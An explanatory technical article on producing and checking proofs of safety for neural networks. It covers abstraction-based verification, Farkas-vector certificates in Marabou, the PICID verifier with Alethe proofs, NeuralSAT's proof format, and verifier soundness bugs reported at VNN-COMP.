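# Combining a verifier's proof and an abstraction's proof into one safety guarantee for a neural network

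## What do a verifier, an abstraction and a certificate each contribute?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. It aims to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover all of them. Programs called verifiers attempt these proofs, but they slow down sharply as networks grow. One common remedy is to have the verifier check a smaller network that stands in for the original.

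A network $f$ is safe if no input in a set $P$ leads it to an output in a set $Q$ of unsafe outputs. If the verifier examined only a smaller network $\hat f$, the claim that $f$ is safe depends on two results: $\hat f$ is safe, and $\hat f$ allows every output that $f$ can produce on $P$. The programs that compute these results can have bugs, so *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching to each result a proof that a separate program can check.

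### The network and the query

A feed-forward network computes its output one layer at a time. For an input $x$ and $L$ layers,

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = \phi_k(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k) \quad (k = 1, \dots, L), \qquad y = h_L.$$

Here $W_k$ is a weight matrix and $b_k$ a bias vector, both fixed after training. The activation function $\phi_k$ acts on each neuron separately. In a ReLU network it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, though the last layer usually has no activation function. A ReLU neuron is active when $z > 0$ and outputs $z$; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If the phase of every neuron (active or inactive) is fixed, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. Verification is difficult because the phases are not known in advance.

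*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons in a row. The first neuron computes $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the second computes $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2v_1)$, and the output is $y = v_2$. For the input $(1, 2)$, the first neuron receives $-1$ and outputs 0, so $v_2$ and $y$ are also 0.

A verification query is the triple $\langle f, P, Q\rangle$ together with the question whether

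$$\exists x.\; x \in P \,\wedge\, f(x) \in Q.$$

If such an input exists, the query is SAT (satisfiable) and the input is a counterexample to safety. If none exists, the query is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the network is safe for this query. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in different notation, where $Q$ stands for the safe outputs and the search is for an input whose output violates $Q$.

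Their example of a safety property comes from ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, in which a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network receives five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the relative speeds, and chooses among five pieces of advice. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. As a query, $P$ is a box with an interval for each measurement, and $Q$ contains the outputs for which the network chooses "clear of conflict". These networks are small, with 300 neurons in six layers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a contest that has run every year since 2020.

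*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier as sound if, whenever it reports a network safe, no counterexample exists. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the query. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the verifier PyRAT as sound and complete for ReLU networks. An incomplete verifier, which sometimes answers "unknown", is still acceptable, but an unsound one can report an unsafe network safe. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples inputs, optimises towards the extremes of the output, and reports UNSAT if the extremes it found stay clear of $Q$. The true extremes may lie further out, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

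These are properties of an algorithm on paper. A sound algorithm with a bug in its implementation gives unsound answers.

### Why UNSAT is the hard answer to check

A SAT answer includes a counterexample, which anyone can check by running $f$ on that input and looking at the output. The competition organisers ignore any output values a tool submits with its counterexample and recompute them in a reference environment. The check takes one run of the network, though rounding can make the result unclear in cases very close to the boundary of $Q$.

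An UNSAT answer is a claim about every point of $P$, so no single run of the network can confirm it. There is probably no shortcut that always works, either. As Isac and colleagues recall, the verification problem is NP-complete even for networks with only ReLU activations and properties that only set lower and upper bounds on inputs and outputs. It is this hard because a small ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is 0 exactly when at least one of them is 1, so one neuron can test one clause. The constraint $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) \le 0$ forces a variable $x$ between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly solve the verification problem for all such networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

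The competition includes one such benchmark, SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester. It turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas into networks with one hidden layer, so the right verdict is known before any verifier runs.

Every SAT query has short evidence, namely the input. Because the problem is NP-complete, if every UNSAT query also had short evidence that was quick to check, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Every UNSAT query has a proof, but some of these proofs are probably bound to be enormous. In the search method that Isac and colleagues work with, the verifier splits the query into cases according to the phases of neurons, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which is why a network with fewer neurons is attractive.

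### What a smaller network contributes

The abstract network $\hat f$ may return a set of outputs for each input. It over-approximates $f$ on $P$ if

$$\forall x \in P.\; f(x) \in \hat f(x).$$

If this holds and no output set $\hat f(x)$ with $x \in P$ intersects $Q$, then no $f(x)$ with $x \in P$ can be in $Q$, because $f(x)$ lies inside $\hat f(x)$. UNSAT for the abstract network therefore implies UNSAT for the original.

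The original network can be safe even when the abstract network is not. Suppose outputs of 5 or more are unsafe, and the original network produces values between 0 and 3 on $P$. An abstract network that allows values from 0 to 4 is safe, so the original is safe too. An abstract network that allows values from 0 to 6 also covers the original, but its query is SAT because it allows 5.5. This counterexample is spurious, since the original never outputs 5.5. To detect such cases, the tool runs $f$ on the counterexample's input. If $f$ is unsafe there, the counterexample is real and the search ends. Otherwise, the tool refines $\hat f$, making it larger and more exact, and tries again.

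Over-approximation therefore makes it sound to verify the smaller network instead of $f$. A smaller network that merely resembles $f$, such as one trained to imitate it, might be safe on all of $P$ while $f$ is not.

The word "abstraction" has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. Many verifiers perform abstract interpretation, which keeps the original network but simplifies the sets of values passing through it. They push a whole set of inputs through the layers at once, replacing the exact set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it. PyRAT does this with zonotopes, which are a kind of symmetric polytope. The method of Elboher and colleagues simplifies the network itself, and a verifier then receives the result as a new query. CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, can do both. It competes at VNN-COMP with zonotopes and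 also supplies the shrunken networks for Elboher and colleagues.

The plainest form of abstract interpretation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. For a neuron with weights $w_i$, bias $b$ and inputs between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lower bound before activation is

$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b,$$

and exchanging $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the upper bound. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the bounds after activation.

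Isac and colleagues ask whether the toy network can produce an output between 0.25 and 0.5 when $x_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ is between $-1$ and 1. The first neuron computes $v_1 = x_1 - x_2$, which is at least $2 - 1 = 1$ and at most $3 - (-1) = 4$, so $v_1$ lies in $[1, 4]$. Then $-2v_1$ lies in $[-8, -2]$, ReLU maps every value in that interval to 0, and the output is exactly 0. The intervals alone therefore show that the query is UNSAT.

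Interval bound propagation is sound, but it is not complete because intervals don't record how neurons depend on one another. For example, if two neurons each copy the same input $x$ from $[0, 1]$ and the output is their difference, the true output is always 0, but the intervals only give $[-1, 1]$.

CORA also uses interval bounds to build the smaller network. The bounds identify neurons in a layer whose values lie in similar ranges. CORA removes these neurons and turns the biases of the next layer into intervals wide enough to contain whatever the removed neurons could have contributed. Because these biases are intervals, $\hat f$ returns sets. If an interval is too narrow, $\hat f$ no longer covers $f$, and a correct proof that $\hat f$ is safe does not establish that $f$ is safe.

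### What a certificate contributes

There are two ways to gain confidence in a program's answers. One is to prove once that the program is correct for all inputs. The other is to have the program produce a certificate with each answer, which a separate, much simpler program can use to confirm that answer.

In 1997 George Necula introduced a form of the second approach called proof-carrying code. A computer that receives a program from an untrusted source needs to know that the program will not, for instance, overwrite memory that is not its own. In Necula's scheme, the sender must supply a proof of safety with the program, and the recipient checks that proof instead of analysing the code. It does not matter who wrote the program or how the sender found the proof, because tampering with the program or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves a program that is still safe. According to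 *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025), the term now also covers programming languages, such as Agda and Rocq, in which one writes a program and its proof together.

SAT solvers, named for the Boolean satisfiability problem, adopted the same division of labour. When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can write out the clauses it derived, in order, ending with the empty clause, which nothing satisfies. A checker then confirms that each step is legitimate. It doesn't need the solver's search heuristics, which account for most of the solver's complexity.

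The case for certificates in neural network verification rests mostly on the difficulty of proving the verifier itself correct. Komendantskaya reports the view that such a proof would be close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library spread over several platforms. The proof would also no longer hold after a change to the code. Komendantskaya requires a certificate checker to be significantly simpler than the verifier and to give strong guarantees of its own correctness. A checker as complex as the verifier would be just as hard to prove correct. Isac and colleagues kept the checker simple by reducing most of the check to arithmetic on Farkas vectors, which are lists of multipliers that combine linear constraints into an evident contradiction.

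A certificate covers only one of the verifier's answers. If the checker accepts the certificate, that answer holds even if the verifier has many bugs, as long as none of them corrupted that run. If the checker rejects it, the answer is unproven, but the network may still be safe.

### Verifiers that returned wrong answers

At VNN-COMP 2023, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported every instance of a vision transformer benchmark as safe. No participant had a counterexample to any of them, so nothing in the results contradicted the claim. The claim later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for building SoundnessBench, a set of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Any "safe" verdict on an instance with a planted counterexample is a mistake. They trained each network to misclassify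 the planted points by a small margin and to resist the usual attacks everywhere else. This was meant to make a verifier's quick preliminary search miss the planted points, so that the real verification procedure would have to run.

Three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, have reported instances as safe despite known counterexamples. On one convolutional network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported all nine instances as safe in one of its two modes and six in the other, while NeuralSAT reported nine and three. The planted points lie very close to the decision boundary, but the cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds, rather than rounding error. Its average-pooling code was written for windows that move by exactly their own width, and it returned wrong bounds without warning for other windows. The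 library's developers have since fixed the bug.

The field has long relied on comparing tools with one another, but in this case two verifiers agreed because they shared a component. Benchmarks like SoundnessBench catch such errors and work on any verifier, whereas certificates, as Zhou and colleagues point out, are available only from verifiers equipped to produce them. However, a verifier that passes a benchmark may still be wrong on the next query.

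The 2026 competition shows how much trust in verifiers' answers currently depends on comparing tools with each other. Ladner and colleagues list 955 penalised results for the newcomer Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Not all of these are false claims of safety, because the count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, and a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples accounts for part of Agate's total. A team at Stony Brook University wrote the second-place verifier, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It has no penalties, which for its UNSAT answers means that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

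The right answer is generally unknown, so when tools disagree, the scoring rules place the burden of proof on the one that reports a counterexample. A wrong UNSAT answer earns the same ten points as a correct one if nobody refutes it. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN earned points for 1,982 UNSAT answers without having to submit a proof for any of them. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal, as Kaulen and colleagues did the year before.

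## How does a verifier prove safety in a form others can check?

Isac and colleagues added proofs for UNSAT answers to Marabou in 2022. As far as they knew, it was the first verifier to produce them. Marabou's 2023 version is among the verifiers that reported unsafe networks as safe. Elboher and colleagues use Marabou with proof production to show that the abstract network is safe. Its method is easiest to follow on the toy network from the previous section, which has two inputs and two hidden neurons.

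### The query as linear constraints

Marabou turns a query into constraints on real-valued variables. Each hidden neuron gets two variables: $z_i$ for the value it receives and $v_i$ for the value it outputs. The toy query, which asks whether $y$ can lie between 0.25 and 0.5, becomes three equations,

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = -2v_1, \qquad y = v_2,$$

a set of bounds,

$$2 \le x_1 \le 3, \quad -1 \le x_2 \le 1, \quad v_1 \ge 0, \quad 0.25 \le v_2 \le 0.5, \quad 0.25 \le y \le 0.5,$$

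and two ReLU constraints, $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$.

The equations contain the network's weights, and most of the bounds come from $P$ and $Q$. Since $v_2$ equals $y$, it has the same bounds, and $v_1 \ge 0$ because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The toy network has no biases, but a bias can be written in the same form as an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds are equal.

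Isac and colleagues also cap $z_1$ at 0.5 in their version of the example, but the steps below don't need this cap. On these inputs $z_1$ is at least 1, so the cap would contradict the first equation before any search began.

### Simplex and case splits

Without the ReLU constraints, the equations and bounds form a linear programme, which the Simplex algorithm can solve. Simplex keeps an assignment of values that satisfies every equation, though some variables may be outside their bounds. It picks one of those variables, finds an equation that expresses it in terms of others, and changes one of the others to bring it back within its bounds. It also rewrites the equations by adding multiples of some to others, so every equation remains a linear combination of the original ones. It stops when all variables are within their bounds, or when a variable is out of bounds and every other variable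 in its equation is already at a bound that prevents the change needed to bring it back.

On the toy query, Simplex can find the solution $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $z_1 = 1$, $v_1 = 0$, $z_2 = 0$, $v_2 = y = 0.25$. This satisfies all the equations and bounds, but the network cannot produce these values, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(1)$ is 1, not 0, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0)$ is 0, not 0.25. So the solution is not a counterexample, and the verifier has to account for the ReLU constraints.

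It does so by picking a neuron $i$ and splitting the query into two copies, one in which the neuron is active, with $v_i = z_i$ and $z_i \ge 0$, and one in which it is inactive, with $v_i = 0$ and $z_i \le 0$. That neuron's ReLU constraint is linear in both copies. The verifier runs Simplex on each copy and splits again where necessary. If it finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, the query is SAT. If every copy ends in a contradiction, the query is UNSAT, and the verifier needs a way to write those contradictions down.

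### A vector that proves a contradiction

Take the copy in which both neurons are active. With everything moved to one side, it has five equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1 - x_2 - z_1 &= 0 && (1)\\
-2v_1 - z_2 &= 0 && (2)\\
v_2 - y &= 0 && (3)\\
z_1 - v_1 &= 0 && (4)\\
z_2 - v_2 &= 0 && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

Let $V$ be the column vector of all variables, $A$ the matrix with one row per equation, and $l$ and $u$ the column vectors of lower and upper bounds, with infinite entries where a variable has no bound. The constraints are $AV = 0$ and $l \le V \le u$.

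Farkas' lemma is a classical result about when linear constraints contradict each other. In the variant that Isac and colleagues use, exactly one of two things is true. Either some $V$ satisfies the constraints, or there is a Farkas vector $w$, with one number per equation, such that

$$\max_{l \le V \le u} \; w^\top A V < 0.$$

Such a $w$ rules out a solution. To see why, suppose some $V$ satisfied all the constraints. Then $AV = 0$, so $w^\top A V = 0$. But $V$ also lies within the bounds, where $w^\top A V$ is always negative. That is a contradiction, so no such $V$ exists.

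The maximum is easy to compute as well. Multiplying out $w^\top A V$ gives a sum $\sum_j c_j V_j$. Each variable can take any value within its own bounds regardless of the others, so the largest value of the sum is

$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j u_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j l_j.$$

For the toy query, $w = [-2, 1, 0, -2, 0]^\top$ works. It takes equation (1) times $-2$, equation (2) once and equation (4) times $-2$. In the sum $z_1$ and $v_1$ cancel, leaving

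$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - z_2 = 0.$$

Since $x_1$ is at least 2, $x_2$ is at most 1 and $z_2$ is at least 0, the left-hand side is at most $-2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 - 0 = -2$. It can never be 0, so the two neurons cannot both be active in a counterexample.

The harder direction of the lemma is that a suitable $w$ exists whenever the constraints contradict each other. Isac and colleagues prove it by showing how to build $w$ during the Simplex run. Checking a certificate doesn't rely on this direction. If it were false, the verifier might fail to prove some correct answers, but the check would still reject every wrong one.

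In the toy query, Simplex derives the equation $z_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, this gives $z_2 = -2$, but $z_2$ must be at least 0. Raising it would require a smaller $x_1$ or a larger $x_2$, but $x_1$ is already at its lower bound and $x_2$ at its upper bound. The entries of $w$ are the multipliers that produced this equation from the original five. A verifier can track them by adding a marker variable, fixed at zero, to each original equation. Whenever Simplex combines equations, each marker's coefficient shows the multiplier applied to its equation.

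### Vectors for bounds that tighten

Verifiers usually derive tighter bounds from the ones they start with. If an equation expresses $x_i$ in terms of other variables, the bounds on those variables may imply a tighter bound on $x_i$, which may in turn tighten others. A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times. Storing a proof of each step would use a lot of memory, and most steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction.

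Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector justifies its bound directly from the ground bounds, which are the bounds in the query plus any added by case splits. For $n$ variables and $m$ equations, storage is therefore proportional to $n \cdot m$, no matter how many times the bounds change.

Write $w^l_i$ and $w^u_i$ for the two vectors of variable $x_i$. All of them start at zero. When the verifier uses an equation $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$ to tighten the upper bound of $x_i$, it sets

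$$w^u_i := \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, w^u_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, w^l_j + \mathrm{coef}(e),$$

where $\mathrm{coef}(e)$ is the vector that produces the equation from the rows of $A$. The rule for lower bounds exchanges $w^u_j$ and $w^l_j$. The signs work as they do in interval bound propagation.

In the toy case with both neurons active, three such steps lead to the contradiction:

- Equation (1) gives $z_1 \ge 2 - 1 = 1$, with the vector $[1, 0, 0, 0, 0]^\top$.
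- Equation (4) gives $v_1 \ge 1$. The new vector is the previous one plus one copy of equation (4), which is $[1, 0, 0, 1, 0]^\top$.
- Equation (2) gives $z_2 \le -2$. Its vector is $-2$ times the previous one plus one copy of equation (2), which is $[-2, 1, 0, -2, 0]^\top$.

The upper bound of $z_2$ is now $-2$, which contradicts its lower bound of 0. Subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's vector always gives a Farkas vector for such a contradiction. Here the lower bound is a ground bound with a zero vector, so the result is the same $w$ as before.

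A case split adds new ground bounds and resets their vectors to zero. The other vectors carry over unchanged into both copies, because ground bounds only get tighter. A vector that proved $x_i \le 3$ before the split still proves that or a tighter bound.

### The proof tree

Each copy of the query that ends in a contradiction becomes a leaf of the proof tree, and each case split becomes an inner node. If the verifier splits the toy query first on neuron 1 and then, where neuron 1 is active, on neuron 2, the tree has three leaves:

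| Case | Constraints added | Evidence of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | $v_1 = 0$, $z_1 \le 0$ | $[-1, 0, 0]^\top$ gives $-x_1 + x_2 + z_1 = 0$, but the left side is at most $-1$ |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | $v_1 = z_1$, $z_1 \ge 0$, $v_2 = 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | $v_2 = 0$ contradicts $v_2 \ge 0.25$ |
| Both active | $v_1 = z_1$, $z_1 \ge 0$, $v_2 = z_2$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | $[-2, 1, 0, -2, 0]^\top$ gives $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - z_2 = 0$, but the left side is at most $-2$ |

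Every neuron is either active or inactive, so any counterexample would fall under one of the leaves. Since each leaf contains a contradiction, there is no counterexample.

The same query also has smaller proof trees. Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 2 first. If neuron 2 is inactive, $v_2 = 0$ contradicts $v_2 \ge 0.25$ as before. If it is active, adding equations (2) and (5) gives $-2v_1 - v_2 = 0$, which is impossible because the left side is at most $-0.25$. This tree has two leaves and does not split on neuron 1. The order of splits can affect proof size far more on a large network. Elboher and colleagues note that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits.

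### Lemmas about ReLUs

Some tighter bounds follow from a ReLU constraint rather than from an equation. For example, if a neuron's input is at most 0, its output is 0. No combination of the rows of $A$ expresses this, so a Farkas vector cannot justify it. Isac and colleagues record such a step as a lemma containing a Farkas vector for the starting bound and the name of the rule the verifier applied. The resulting bound becomes a new ground bound for that node and everything below it.

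Their list has five rules for a neuron with input $z$ and output $v$:

- A positive lower bound on $v$ also holds for $z$.
- A positive lower bound on $z$ also holds for $v$.
- Any upper bound on $v$ also holds for $z$.
- If the upper bound on $z$ is zero or negative, $v$ is at most 0.
- A positive upper bound on $z$ also holds for $v$.

The checker must have the list in advance, and it accepts no other rules.

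One lemma can settle the toy query without a split, which shrinks the proof tree to a single node. Equation (2) and $v_1 \ge 0$ give $z_2 \le 0$, and the fourth rule then gives $v_2 \le 0$, which contradicts $v_2 \ge 0.25$. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which presents algorithms for removing unneeded lemmas from such proofs, includes a similar one-node tree.

### What the checker does

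The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root of the tree match the query. It then visits each node in turn, keeping a list of the equations and ground bounds that apply there.

At an inner node, the proof checker confirms that the children correspond to the two phases of a ReLU constraint in the query. If a child were missing, that phase could contain an undetected counterexample. For each lemma, the checker recomputes the starting bound from the Farkas vector and confirms that the named rule gives the new bound. At a leaf, it multiplies the Farkas vector by the current matrix and confirms that the largest possible value of the result is negative.

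The checker does these steps without searching, so it never has to choose which neuron to split on or run Simplex. Its arithmetic also needs no division, which makes it less prone to numerical errors. Its running time still grows with the size of the tree, so a proof with millions of leaves takes a while to check even though each leaf is simple.

### The 2022 test on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, or 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them and produced more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per UNSAT query.

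The checker rejected 77 leaves because their Farkas vectors did not lead to a contradiction. Verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, and small rounding errors can make a vector invalid. The researchers passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic. It found each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers for these leaves were correct despite the faulty proofs.

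A query's proof is complete only if every leaf passes. Only 77 of the 1.46 million leaves failed, but they were spread across 16 of the 113 queries, so 97 queries had complete proofs without help from cvc5. Most of the 16 had just a few failing leaves, while one had many.

Writing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries. However, Marabou ran with several of its bound-tightening methods switched off because they could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably doesn't include any slowdown from running without them.

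### PICID and the Alethe format

Marabou writes proofs in its own format, which needs a specially written checker. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a verifier that instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. These solvers combine true/false reasoning with reasoning about other subjects, such as linear arithmetic. An independent checker for Alethe, Carcara, already existed.

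An Alethe proof is a list of labeled steps. The first steps import the query's constraints as assumptions. Each later step uses a named rule to derive a clause, which is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. The final step derives the empty clause, as in a SAT solver's proof.

PICID divides the search between two programs. CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, decides which neurons to treat as active or inactive. Marabou looks for a contradiction in the linear constraints that follow from those decisions. When it finds one, it identifies the decisions the contradiction depends on and returns a clause that stops CaDiCaL from trying that combination again anywhere in the search.

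The Farkas vector $w$ shows which decisions matter. For each variable with a nonzero coefficient in $w^\top A V$, PICID looks up where the bounds it used came from. It adds nothing to the clause for a bound from the query, adds the negation of the decision for a bound from a decision, and traces a bound from a lemma back through the lemma's proof. This requires every decision to be a bound, so PICID gives each neuron an extra variable $a_i = v_i - z_i$, which is never negative. A neuron is active if $a_i \le 0$ and inactive if $v_i \le 0$.

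Suppose CaDiCaL makes neuron 1 of the toy network active and then neuron 2 inactive. The contradiction between $v_2 \le 0$ and $v_2 \ge 0.25$ depends only on the second decision, so the first clause is "neuron 2 is active". With neuron 2 active, the equations combine to $-2v_1 - v_2 + a_2 = 0$, whose left side is at most $-0.25$. Only the bound $a_2 \le 0$ comes from a decision, so the second clause is "neuron 2 is inactive". The two clauses contradict each other, so the search ends without trying the case where neuron 1 is inactive. In the three-leaf tree above, the verifier had to handle that case separately.

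#### Merging the two logs

CaDiCaL records its reasoning in a format called LRAT. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) illustrates the format with four clauses about two statements $p$ and $q$: (1) $p$ or $q$, (2) $p$ or not $q$, (3) not $p$ or $q$, and (4) not $p$ or not $q$. No assignment of true or false to $p$ and $q$ satisfies all four. The LRAT proof first adds clause (5), which is $p$, with the hint "1, 2". If $p$ were false, clause (1) would make $q$ true, and clause (2) would then fail. The proof then adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4", because clause (5) makes $p$ true, clause (3) makes $q$ true, and clause (4) then fails. The hints list the clauses in the order the checker needs them, so it never has to search for them.

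PICID translates these LRAT steps directly into Alethe. Marabou's Farkas vectors need slightly more work because Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic requires a multiplier for every constraint in the contradiction, including the bounds, and Marabou's vectors contain multipliers only for the equations. Alethe's format is closer to the textbook form of the certificate, which *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states for constraints $Av \le b$ as a vector $\lambda \ge 0$ with $\lambda^\top A = 0$ and $\lambda^\top b < 0$.

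The missing multipliers follow from the coefficients $c_j$ in $w^\top A V$. If $c_j$ is positive, PICID multiplies $u_j - V_j \ge 0$ by $c_j$. If it is negative, PICID multiplies $V_j - l_j \ge 0$ by $-c_j$. For the toy vector $[-2, 1, 0, -2, 0]^\top$ this gives

$$(-2x_1 + 2x_2 - z_2) + 2(x_1 - 2) + 2(1 - x_2) + z_2 = -2.$$

The first bracket on the left equals 0 and the other terms cannot be negative, so the sum should be at least 0. But all the variables cancel, leaving $-2$. PICID does this calculation with arbitrary-precision numbers so that the translation adds no rounding errors of its own.

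The paper prints a complete proof, roughly 50 lines long, for a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons. About half of it lists the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. Each leaf then takes one arithmetic step and one or two logical ones. The last line combines "neuron 1 is not active" with "neuron 1 is not inactive" to get the empty clause.

PICID can also split a query into smaller ones and solve them in parallel. Each worker has its own copies of CaDiCaL and Marabou, and all of them write to the same proof file. Once every worker returns UNSAT, one of them adds the final steps, which combine the results into a proof for the whole query. The workers do no further preprocessing, so a true/false variable refers to the same neuron in every part of the file.

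#### How well PICID works

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues ran PICID on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP: ACAS Xu (180 queries), Cersyve (20 queries on networks of 64 to 198 neurons), SafeNLP (1,080 queries on networks of 128 neurons) and MNIST_FC (540 queries on networks of 512 to 1,024 neurons). Their baseline was a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs. The time limit was 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes for the other two. The times in this table are averages over the UNSAT queries that every method in the comparison solved.

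| Benchmark | Verifier | UNSAT answers | Proofs accepted | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Marabou with Alethe | 82 | 82 | 522 | 395 |
| | PICID | 95 | 94 | 226 | 114 |
| | PICID, parallel | 110 | 98 | 128 | 288 |
| | NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 49 | 731 |
| Cersyve | Marabou with Alethe | 7 | 5 | 174 | 103 |
| | PICID | 8 | 5 | 64 | 27 |
| | PICID, parallel | 10 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
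| SafeNLP | Marabou with Alethe | 202 | 156 | 94 | 62 |
| | PICID | 246 | 200 | 19 | 10 |
| | PICID, parallel | 263 | 216 | 9 | 15 |
| MNIST_FC | Marabou with Alethe | 165 | 157 | 343 | 8 |
| | PICID | 209 | 201 | 75 | 3 |
| | PICID, parallel | 215 | 207 | 50 | 8 |

On these queries PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the baseline, and 4 to 10 times as fast with 16 cores. Parallel solving made the proofs slower to check on three of the four benchmarks. The researchers suspect this is because the workers do not share clauses, so the proof file may contain several proofs of similar facts. General-purpose SMT solvers can also produce Alethe proofs, but in preliminary experiments cvc5 did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

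They report that over 99% of the PICID proofs that Carcara finished checking were valid (527 of 532 in the parallel runs). Carcara ran out of time or memory on another 12 proofs. Another 54 answers had no proof because Marabou settled the query during preprocessing, and PICID does not produce proofs for that stage. Overall, Carcara accepted proofs for 88% of the 598 UNSAT answers in the parallel runs.

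Four of the five proofs that failed came from Cersyve, the benchmark with the fewest queries. Its networks are small, and the failures came from numerical instability rather than size. Carcara rejected two proofs as invalid. In others, Marabou detected that one of its own Farkas vectors did not work and marked the step as a "hole", a claim without a proof. Carcara accepts the rest of such a proof but reports it as incomplete.

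One of the incomplete proofs was for a wrong answer, because PICID had reported UNSAT on a Cersyve query for which Marabou found a counterexample. Anyone who accepted only complete proofs would have rejected that answer even without knowing about the counterexample. The holes in the proof also showed which parts of the search might contain the mistake.

### Shorter proofs from NeuralSAT

A proof can leave out the Farkas vectors if the checker finds the contradictions itself. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, propose a format that lists only the case splits. They added it to NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. It should suit most verifiers that split on neurons, since it doesn't depend on how a verifier reasons within each case.

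Their example is a network with four hidden neurons, whose proof has four leaves:

- neuron 4 is inactive;
- neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive;
- neurons 4, 2 and 1 are all active;
- neurons 4 and 2 are active and neuron 1 is inactive.

This and the statement of the query make up the whole proof. The first leaf covers 8 of the 16 combinations of phases.

For each leaf, the checker builds an optimisation problem from the network, the query and the listed phases, and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. If Gurobi finds no solution, the leaf passes. Neurons whose phase the leaf leaves open, such as neuron 3 in the example, may require variables restricted to 0 or 1, so Gurobi may have to split the problem into further cases. In Duong and colleagues' tests, the problems from NeuralSAT's proofs contained 601 undecided neurons on average. The checker has only 800 lines of code, but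 it leaves most of the computation to Gurobi, a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as the verifiers do. The researchers assume that Gurobi is correct and suggest running several different solvers as a safeguard.

The approach handles larger networks. On 400 UNSAT problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for solving and checking together, NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. Part of that gap exists because Marabou is the slower verifier, so Duong and colleagues also compared the two checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

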